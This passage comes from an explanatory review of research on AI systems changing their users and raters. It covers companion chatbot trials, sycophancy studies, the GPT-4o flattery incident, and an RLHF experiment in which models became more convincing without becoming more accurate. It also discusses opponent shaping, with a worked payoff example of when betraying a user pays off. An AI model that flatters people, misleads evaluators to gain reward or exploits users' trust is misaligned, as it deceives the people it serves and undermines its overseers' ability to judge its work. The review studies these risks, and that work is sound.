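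Repeated use is the most likely cause of the increase in depth, although the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. The topics also changed from day to day, from the foundations of a healthy relationship to personal boundaries. If everyone took them in the same order, the topics could explain some of the increase. The analysis also includes only people who completed all five sessions, which leaves out anyone who stopped because they disliked the chatbot.

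Personalisation did affect a few outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details in users' messages rose fastest with the chatbot that had a memory, even though its users didn't report revealing more. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow advice. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions on how to personalise may have put people off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier chats also made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. A chatbot that adapts to someone through memory therefore doesn't necessarily change them more, at least in the first month.

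People also bring expectations from one chatbot to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 people who already had an AI companion, such as a character on Replika, as they talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new one. A company that studied only its own chatbot could easily attribute users' attachment to its design when they had partly brought that attachment with them.

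### Six months of real use

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied people who chose for themselves when to use an assistant, unlike the participants in these experiments, who talked to a chatbot on a schedule because researchers paid or asked them to. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed 812,650 conversations between 11,905 people and Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that they could observe people near the start of their use. They also sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users.

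Across all users, average sentence length and the number of messages per conversation both grew by about 50% over the six months. People increasingly asked for text generation and research instead of simple facts. When Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals from their first quarter of active days to their last, sentences became only 6% to 10% longer, so individuals learning to use the tool seems to explain only a small part of the overall growth in sentence length. Users' task completion rate rose by at most 2%.

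New users explain the gap. Suppose 100 people write ten-word sentences in April, and by September another 100 have joined who write twenty-word ones. The average rises from ten words to fifteen, although nobody has changed how they write. People who joined Copilot later behaved differently from the start, and so did those who went on to use it heavily. Mistaking a change in who uses an assistant for a change in individual users could also produce false evidence of shaping. If an assistant's average user becomes more trusting over a year, the assistant may have made people trust it, or it may have attracted people who were already trusting.

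A larger change within individuals was that they used Copilot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic towards the end, as they settled on what worked for them. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, light and moderate users instead widened their range of tasks and topics. Hicke and Tomlinson trust the WildChat results less because they could identify users only by their IP addresses.

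Stable habits don't rule out the changes that the experiments found. A student could send the same kind of request every week while getting worse at essays or fonder of the chatbot, and neither change would appear in the logs. Hicke and Tomlinson also measured average changes, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Still, their data are evidence against the idea that using an assistant quickly transforms how most people behave towards it. The data also give a company some reason not to train an assistant to cause such a change, since there is little to gain from trying to change habits that barely move.

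### Bias, conflict and skill

An assistant can affect decisions that people later make without it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers amplified this bias to 65%. Other people then did the task while seeing the algorithm's answers, and their rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. Seeing another person's answers had no such effect.

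People became more biased because they used a biased system, which is a serious harm, but the algorithm had not learned to shape their judgement. Its bias came from training, which rewarded it for matching the answers in its data and not for changing what anyone thought. It would have given the same answers if nobody had ever seen them.

The effects of sycophancy are closer to a change that training could reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one about a conflict with another person. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. They also trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use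 it again.

A company that trains on ratings would therefore favour the flattering answers that leave people less willing to make up after a conflict. Training would reward the high ratings rather than the unwillingness, so it would produce the same flattery if users rated it just as highly but remained ready to apologise. Users' greater wish to return is different, because future visits could themselves earn reward if the company trained on them.

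*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks and used a sample representative of the US population. By the end of the three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

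These effects also come from design, since the researchers chose how sycophantic the chatbots would be. They matter for shaping because the two changes could reinforce each other. A person who finds friends less satisfying has one more reason to return to the chatbot, and a system that gained from repeat visits would benefit from that dissatisfaction.

Experiments on learning show that the effect of using an AI assistant can depend on how it is designed. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a chatbot with the same underlying model that gave hints prepared with teachers' help. These students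 scored 127% higher in practice than students without AI, and about the same on the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some people learned well with AI, particularly if they asked it for explanations instead of having it do the work. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it measured how much they had learned that day, not whether they had lost an existing skill.

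*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of existing expertise.

None of the assistants in these experiments was trained on what happened to its users later, so the students' loss is a side effect, like the satnav owner's fading memory of routes. But a student who learns less may need more help next term, and a company that trained its assistant on months of use would count that help as a success. The evidence therefore shows lasting changes that such training could reinforce, but it doesn't show that any system has learned to produce them.

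### The case for a longer horizon

Denton and colleagues argue that developers should rely less on what users like in the moment. They call this reliance, and the neglect of longer-term consequences that comes with it, "alignment myopia". Quick answers and sympathetic replies tend to earn good ratings immediately, while the harm to a person's skills or friendships appears too late to affect the rating.

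*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is reasonable by itself, but over several weeks the answers may keep the user from facing the situation honestly. Ratings of individual answers would not penalise this. The paper proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, in which the assistant may challenge them.

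Some risks can also be recognised only over longer periods. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in one conversation, but may signal serious trouble if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. The amount of text can be the same in both cases, so a system that ignores dates can't distinguish them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to measure how users change and to turn these measurements into rewards or limits for training.

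The practical obstacle is working out which of many answers caused a result weeks later. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to approach this, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Score each answer for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being.** For example, an answer might earn points for inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that such answers help people in the long run.
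- **Train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out.** The assistant then earns a reward whenever the prediction improves. If the predicted chance of a good outcome goes from 40% to 60%, 50% and finally 70%, the rewards are 20, −10 and 20. They add up to 30, the overall improvement, so the assistant gains nothing by making things worse and then better again.
- **Compare whole conversations by their results.** Training would favour those that people later regret less, but collecting these judgements takes time.

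All three methods still require someone to define a good outcome. Denton and colleagues cite recommender systems as a warning, since platforms that moved from clicks to "long-term value" often measured it by how long users stayed, which can make problems such as addiction worse.

### More time to change the user

A longer horizon also gives a system more to gain from changing people, as in the example of the documentary viewer. Figures from Kirk and colleagues suggest how this might happen with an assistant. Suppose a company trained its chatbot on how engaging people found it. Using ratings from the twentieth session instead of the first would reduce a relationship-seeking model's advantage from 11 points to 4, so the longer horizon would help.

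Now suppose the company rewarded its model for how much people want AI companionship. One conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later, but a month of conversations raised it by 5.8 points. Training over a short horizon would give the relationship-seeking model little or no reward, while training over a long one would reward it for changing what people want. A longer horizon can therefore help or harm, depending on which outcome the company rewards.

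Measuring well-being instead of use reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Most measures of well-being ask people how they feel about their lives or whether they regret a decision. An assistant could reduce regret by helping someone choose the right job, or by persuading them afterwards that they had. It could raise satisfaction by improving a friendship, or by lowering what the user expects from friends. The questionnaire would record the same improvement either way. People's goals also change for other reasons over such periods, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so their final answers may not measure how well they achieved what they first wanted.

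It is harder for an assistant to improve an outcome just by making users feel more confident when the outcome doesn't depend on their own judgement. For example, a chatbot can't raise students' scores this way on the exam that Bastani and colleagues had them take without AI. If a user had quarrelled with a friend, a company could ask the friend whether the quarrel had been resolved, though this raises privacy problems. Many things people want from an assistant can't be checked independently of the user's judgement.

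Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by making the long-term mode optional. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or coach them, and could overrule it or leave. This is a real safeguard at first, but it weakens over time if the assistant influences whether people want to leave, since someone who has come to depend on a coach may keep choosing it for that reason. Anderson and colleagues accept that people can also be steered by defaults and labels, and want companies to audit both.

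They also suggest using follow-up surveys first to evaluate assistants, and as training signals only once researchers have validated them. That order seems sensible, because a survey is more likely to reveal harm when no system has had the chance to learn what raises the score. But a company that tests many versions and always releases the one with the best survey results after three months may still select for changes in users, much as population-based training selected for delayed effects in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

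## Raters and user ratings that feed later training

Training on ratings can go wrong by rewarding a model for exploiting mistakes that raters already make, or by rewarding it because raters have come to judge differently after reading its answers. An experiment and a well-documented product failure support the first possibility, though the experiment is disputed. For the second, researchers have so far found evidence of only some of the steps involved.

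### When raters miss errors

A reward model is trained to imitate people's judgments, and people in a hurry approve some wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes people approve wrong answers more often.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, which is about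 as much checking as people did in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether a model had been through RLHF. The table shows how often their verdicts were wrong:

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
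|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so the evaluators were close to chance even before the training, and in one case they did worse than chance after it. They spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors. The models had barely become more accurate.

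RLHF made the answers harder to judge, though Wen and colleagues describe this as weakening people's ability to evaluate. The evaluators played no part in the training, and each judged output from both versions of a model. Nothing in the experiment suggests that judging the new answers made them worse at judging the old ones, so this is a case of exploiting a fixed weakness.

The result now looks less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the question task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training program cut them off after roughly 480. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the passage. A model trained this way has little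 chance of learning to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they removed the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy did not return. The original finding therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

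The first author of the original paper told the researchers who re-ran part of the study that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in an earlier experiment had also worked without the full text. The researchers reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the decision to leave out the passage. However, they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how often people would misjudge the repaired model.

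A narrower concern remains, which is that training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate if the reward cannot track correctness. This is less of a worry with annotators who have the source in front of them than with ordinary users, who often ask a chatbot something because they can't check the answer. Chandna and colleagues also separate the two groups. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they add that this has already happened in deployed systems through user feedback.

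### GPT-4o and its users' ratings

Paid annotators follow written instructions, and the company can check their work, whereas users rate their own conversations when they choose and by their own standards. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave user ratings more influence. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within days of the model becoming sycophantic, and a longer account on 2 May.

The company believes that the new reward for thumbs up and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the honest answer scores higher overall, 11 to 10.5. If both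 count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 15 to 14.

Users' taste for agreement, which had pushed the model towards flattery during training, also helped the update pass its review before release. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use it. These users liked the new version. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

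The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It did not say it would stop training on user ratings, which it described as often useful. In its shorter account, OpenAI attributed the failure to a focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

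The faulty version was fully deployed for about three days, so it had little time to influence anyone. But the ratings used to train it came from people who may have been using ChatGPT for more than two years. Earlier versions could have influenced which responses those people rate highly, but it's impossible to tell from either account whether they did.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one way users' reactions can feed into training. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen where ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, and they presume that the choice will help train a future reward model. Cursor's coding assistant also learns from programmers' reactions as they work, whether or not they mean to rate anything.

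### Whether a rater's standard can change

Lodoen and Orchard also claim that people train language models and are then trained by them. Their essay is theoretical and has no data on whether the models train people. The closest experimental evidence comes from researchers who deliberately changed raters' judgments.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple driving game and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. In the basic version, each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. The participants learned these values in advance, so the researchers knew what counted as good play. The researchers varied how people turned those values into a preference.

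Suppose two cars start six moves from a goal worth 50 points, and each move loses one point while each coin adds one. After three moves, the first car has picked up two coins but is seven moves from the goal. The second has driven straight and is three moves away. The first car looks better by partial return, the points scored so far, because it has −3 + 2 = −1 and the second has −3. Regret measures how many points a player's decisions gave up compared with the best possible play. Counting the rest of the journey, the first car will finish with −1 − 7 + 50 = 42 points and the second with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. If driving straight is the best route, the first car's regret is 2 and the second's is 0.

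RLHF usually assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A rater who compares the cars by partial return picks the first one 88% of the time, while a rater who compares them by regret, which counts against a car, picks it 12% of the time. Two raters who want the same things from the game can therefore give a reward model opposite feedback.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other:

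- **Showing the numbers.** People saw the partial return or the regret next to each stretch of driving, without any instruction to use it. With about 40 people in each group, both versions shifted preferences clearly.
- **Teaching the standard.** People learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised applying it. This worked for both, with ten people in each group. When a different group then rated a new game with different values, the lesson about partial return carried over but the lesson about regret did not, possibly because the calculation had tired people out.
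- **Changing the question.** Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a significant shift, and it was small, with nine people per group. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one reworded question significantly moved people towards a standard that the researchers had not been aiming for.

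In most of these experiments, the change in the raters' preferences also helped an algorithm that assumed the intended standard learn a better reward function.

This is good evidence that raters' standards can change while their underlying goals stay the same. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems, because people designed the lessons and the raters gave their judgments soon afterward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, where the difference between such standards largely disappears. They aimed to make human feedback easier for an algorithm to interpret, but a company that tried several wordings and kept the one that gave it the most usable reward model would be selecting for an effect on its raters.

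Raters can also change their behaviour because they know what their ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in experiments by Treiman and colleagues, annotators often adjusted their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Someone might enjoy a flattering reply but press thumbs down to discourage flattery, much as some viewers skip a clip to keep similar ones out of their feed. The rating then doesn't reflect what the rater likes, even though the system hasn't changed the rater's preferences.

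### How stable the judgments are to begin with

A shift in raters' standards is hard to detect if their judgments vary a lot anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of ratings for cases where the same person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent pairs made up 20% of those in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and 36% of those in PluriHarms, where people judge how harmful a request is. One PRISM annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

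The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that in 57% of them the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, which the researchers classified by their own reading of the content.

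The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency is not just noise that averages out. Screening annotators in advance would not easily solve the problem, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

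But consistent annotators are not necessarily better. Someone who gives every request a score of 100 never contradicts themselves, and people who rate near the top of a scale have less room to vary, which could explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

People who form their judgments on the spot may be easier for an assistant to influence, because they have no settled view to defend. The data don't test this, since they show that ratings change but not that reading a model's answers moved them in any particular direction.

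### Following a small shift through training

If many raters shifted in the same direction, the effect on a model could be larger than the shift itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through the arithmetic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suggest that annotators under strain, for instance from reading distressing material for long periods, might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. They have no data from raters and present this as a hypothesis to test.

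Let p be the share of raters who would normally prefer the comforting answer, f the fraction of ratings that people give while under strain, and δ the change in preference that the strain causes. The average preference in the data becomes

p + fδ

With p = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, this is 0.53. A reward model that fits the data exactly must then raise the comforting answer's score, relative to the other answer's, by

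ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

Training then adjusts the language model towards higher scores, while a penalty of strength λ reduces how far it moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ). If the two answers were equally likely at first and λ is 0.1, the odds rise to about 3.3 to 1, and the model gives the comforting answer 77% of the time. A shift of three percentage points among raters therefore produces a shift of 27 points in the model. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a larger λ would shrink the effect.

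More raters would not remove the shift, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, and here they point the same way. Shared working conditions, such as one employer and one stream of upsetting material, make a common direction more plausible. They also make the shift harder to measure, though no smaller, because correlated ratings provide less independent information. With raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much independent information as 48.

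Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what nobody outside the companies knows, including how strongly raters' judgments correlate and whether the people who rank answers also label violent or abusive content. Their most direct prediction is that the more distressing material a rater has seen, the more they prefer unconditional comfort. Only a company with records of individual raters could check this.

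The arithmetic is the same whatever changed the raters. For a claim of shaping, the cause would have to be the model's own answers.

### From one model to the next

For the assistant whose confident summaries gradually make raters less careful, the full loop would run as follows:

1. Raters read its summaries for weeks.
2. The reading changes their standard. They may come to expect a confident tone, or stop checking the sources.
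3. The company trains a new reward model on their ratings, which now favour confident summaries more than before.
4. The next model learns to write more confidently and earns higher scores.
5. Training gives the earlier summaries credit for changing the raters, so later models learn to produce answers that change people further.

The evidence is strongest for the steps that machines carry out. A reward model fits whatever ratings it receives, and in the driving game, changed standards altered what an algorithm learned. Users' ratings also led GPT-4o, a language model, to behave in ways that its makers did not want.

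Only indirect evidence suggests that reading a model's answers changes a rater's standard. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings of cold chatbots slowly rose and their ratings of warm ones slowly fell, so exposure can alter ratings a little. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people absorbed the bias of an algorithm whose answers they saw. But none of these participants were working raters whose later judgments trained the next model. It is also unclear how often paid annotators stay in the job long enough to rate several versions of the same assistant.

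No direct evidence supports the last step, in which training credits earlier answers with the change. Without it, the other four can still produce a steady drift. Suppose raters like best a tone of strength r, and each new model overshoots it by 1 because the reward model slightly exaggerates what people want. After living with the new model, raters move a fifth of the way towards it:

r ← r + 0.2 × 1

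After ten rounds, r has risen by 2, and both the raters and the model have become noticeably more confident in tone. But the model is always 1 away from what raters like best, so it pleases them no better in the tenth round than in the first. This drift could do harm, but it isn't shaping, because nothing has rewarded the model for changing the raters.

A model would gain from changing its raters only if the change made them easier to satisfy, for example, if they stopped checking sources. Even then, ordinary RLHF doesn't credit the model's earlier summaries for the change. Their scores came from a reward model that the company had trained before the raters changed, and the next round scores new summaries by the new standard.

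Two practices could give a model the missing credit for changing how its users rate answers. One is choosing between versions by their ratings after several months of use. A version that had made its users less critical could then win without having given better answers. OpenAI already compares versions by users' ratings, though its account of these tests doesn't mention any that lasted for months. The other is training directly on long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI adopted as a goal after the GPT-4o episode. Like any longer horizon, this would discourage flattery that users tire of, but it would also give the model more to gain from changing its users.

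As with Copilot's users, a change in who takes part can look just like a change in individuals, for instance if people who dislike flattery stop using an assistant. Companies also select annotators, so a new selection rule could suddenly shift the average rating. Lodoen and Orchard describe OpenAI choosing people who often agreed with each other, and Anthropic choosing good writers in the hope that they would be good judges.

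### What weakens the loop

**New raters.** The model's answers can't have changed raters who have never read them. In the formula for a shift in ratings, replacing half of the affected raters with newcomers halves f, so a 3-point shift becomes 1.5 points. The company would lose the replaced raters' experience, as it would under Armstrong and colleagues' rule. Rotating users is impractical, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. Few newcomers are truly unexposed, because people carry expectations from one chatbot to another.

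**Offline batches.** A company can collect ratings on a fixed set of answers and train on them later. This prevents the model from interacting with raters while it learns, but it doesn't stop drift from one batch to the next. The model can also still influence the data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that the answers raters compare usually come from the model itself, so its habits can skew the data even if the raters don't change. Frequent updates, such as Anthropic's weekly ones in 2022, make a batch system more like a live one.

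**Ratings by AI.** Replacing human raters with an AI judge whose parameters stay fixed breaks the loop, because repeated exposure to a tone or fatigue can't change the judge's standard. But it brings back the problem of fixed weaknesses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports tests of reward models and AI judges for superficial preferences, such as for long or heavily structured answers. Across the biases tested, the AI's choice conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. AI judges also learn from human ratings at some point. If those raters' standards had already changed, the judge would preserve the changed standards, and retraining it on new ratings would add any changes since then.

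Checking whether raters agree does little to detect shifts in their judgment, because people who have all shifted in the same direction still agree. A company could learn more by keeping a fixed set of old answers and mixing some into raters' work every few months. If long-serving raters gradually scored these answers differently while each new intake scored them as the previous one had, something about the work would be changing how raters judge. The company could test whether the model's answers were responsible by randomly assigning new raters to read output from either one model or several, then having both groups judge the same old answers.

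## Does opponent shaping describe the human cases?

Researchers developed opponent shaping to study artificial agents, and the feedback loops between AI systems and people may resemble it only superficially. The comparison is worth making if it helps us predict something about people that we couldn't predict from simpler descriptions.

### What opponent shaping could explain

Opponent shaping is attractive partly because it replaces the vague idea of manipulation with quantities that researchers can vary. In the Advantage Alignment rule, for instance, β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape the other party, and the accuracy of the agent's estimate of the other party's gain measures how well it models them. In the example used to explain the rule, an agent that had done well so far learned to give up one point so that the other could gain one. If β were a quarter as large, the adjusted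 value of that move would fall from 1 to −0.5, and training would make the move less likely. With the original β, the value would fall to −0.4 if the agent underestimated the other party's gain as 0.3.

A company's system could be much better at modelling a person than the person is at modelling the system. It can draw on records of millions of people and practise in simulation, while a viewer has only their own history to learn from and little reason to work out why a clip appeared. In the experiments with artificial agents, two shapers often ended up cooperating, but a shaper facing a naive learner often exploited it. If the same holds for people, the danger depends on the gap between the system and the person, not only on how capable the system is.

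Controlling the available options can also be enough to steer a learner. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, Khan and colleagues found that their shaper picked up almost all the coins in the first 20 episodes, especially the "defect" ones. This left mostly "cooperate" coins for the learner, so its early rewards came from cooperating, and it kept cooperating. A feed has similar power over its viewers because it chooses what they see.

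Opponent shaping also suggests how a helpful system could start exploiting its users without any change in its goals. A single policy can build trust and then exploit it, as MAX did in the trust game. A long horizon explains the trust-building but not always the exploitation. Suppose cooperating with a user earns a system 3 per round indefinitely, while betraying the user earns 10 once and then 1 per round because the user has become wary. If each reward counts γ times as much as one a round earlier, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and betrayal is worth 10 + γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, betrayal is worth 11 and cooperation 6. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 19. So a patient system does better by cooperating as long as the relationship has no end and the user reacts to betrayal. It gains from betrayal if the interaction has a known end, as the trust game did, or if the learner keeps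 cooperating while losing, as ShapeLLM's did.

Opponent shaping is largely untested on people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article about M-FOS, calls the method a useful model of future artificial agents and lists shaping humans as future work. No experiment published since appears to have tried LOLA, M-FOS or their successors on people. Dezfouli and colleagues' agents came close, but they used ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed imitation of a person.

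### How people differ from naive learners

LOLA calculates the other agent's next gradient step, but people don't take gradient steps. They can change their minds after one conversation, follow a pattern for its own sake, or guess a system's objective. This is a serious problem for LOLA but a smaller one for M-FOS and ShapeLLM, which discover by trial and error what a learner responds to. Both methods still need the learner to be somewhat predictable.

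People also care about fairness. A naive learner facing extortion cooperates because that earns it the most. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites research by Milinski showing that some people instead punish an extortioner, even though this leaves both players worse off. The artificial learners that M-FOS exploited did not punish it, so a shaper trained only on them could misjudge how much people will tolerate. But people can punish extortion only if they notice it, which is much easier in a two-player game than in a feed.

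Another difference is that people's payoffs are hidden. Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that no method can steer every learner whose payoffs it doesn't know. An informal paper summary, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, adds that manipulation can hide preferences further. If someone can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which sort of person behaves in which way, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about what they want. An observer who can't rule out such manipulation has the same problem. Real influence is weaker, but a company that infers people's tastes from their clicks after years of recommendations faces a mild version of this problem.

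This protects people less than it may seem to. To increase watching, a feed needs only data on which sequences of videos lead to more of it, which its logs contain, and no information about what would make a viewer's life go well.

Another objection is that a system rarely interacts with the same person over thousands of updates, and its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often stay fixed between releases. A system with fixed weights can't discover a new tactic on one user through trial and error, but it can still use tactics it learned earlier, as MAX did with people.

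The hardest objection to answer is that rewarding immediate approval explains most of the evidence without any theory of how people learn. It explains GPT-4o's flattery, the appeal of warm chatbots, and the bad advice that Williams and colleagues' models gave to users who rewarded it. Even lasting changes in taste may not require shaping, since Dean and Morgenstern showed that a feed can produce them by repeatedly showing viewers anything they mildly like. Opponent shaping is needed as an explanation only when a system gives up reward to change someone, and nobody has yet shown that a deployed system does this.

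### How a system could practise on people

A system that has too few repeated encounters with people can practise on a model that imitates them. Dezfouli and colleagues trained such a model on records of several hundred people doing a task that took minutes. A model for an assistant to practise on would need records of how people change over months, including in response to tactics that no assistant has tried yet.

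Pooling data from many users also helps, because a system can observe a thousand people once instead of restarting one person a thousand times. Suppose an early choice raises a user's reward six months later by 0.01 standard deviations. Nobody could detect this effect in one person, but a comparison of two random groups of about 157,000 users each would detect it four times out of five. The largest platforms have far more users than that.

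But the data must link the early choice to the later reward, and the company must use that link to train the system or to choose between versions. Pooling data across users also depends on them reacting in similar ways. If the same treatment makes half of them keener and half of them wary, the average effect may be zero.

Memory lets a system tell such users apart, much as it let Khan and colleagues' shaper keep track of each learner. But a chatbot learns to use its memory for shaping only if its training covers several sessions and counts the later rewards.

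### The three loops compared

The methods and theorems for artificial agents suggested six requirements for shaping. The human cases meet them unevenly:

| Requirement | Feed and viewer | Assistant and user | Rater and next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person keeps learning, and the system affects what they learn | Yes. Switching on X's algorithm moved some opinions | Yes. Attachment, skills and expectations changed in experiments | Plausible, with only indirect evidence |
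| The system gains when the person changes | Possible, if new tastes increase engagement | Possible, if dependence increases use and use earns reward | Only if raters become easier to satisfy |
| Training counts rewards that arrive after the change | Sometimes, over hours or a session; retraining may extend this | Rarely within training; choosing versions by long-term use could do it | Not within a round; choosing versions by later ratings could do it |
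| The system has information about how the person learns | Yes, in long click histories | Sometimes, through memory | Little, since ratings usually concern single answers |
| The system gets enough practice | Yes, over very many sessions | Many users, but few known rewards that span months | Few rounds with the same raters |
| The person doesn't shape back (for exploitation) | Partly. Some viewers choose clicks to steer the feed | Partly. Users can object, correct it or leave | Partly. Some raters adjust their ratings to teach the model |

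The feed comes closest to opponent shaping, mainly because it has long records and an enormous number of short interactions. But its training often covers too short a period to reward it for slow changes in users' tastes.

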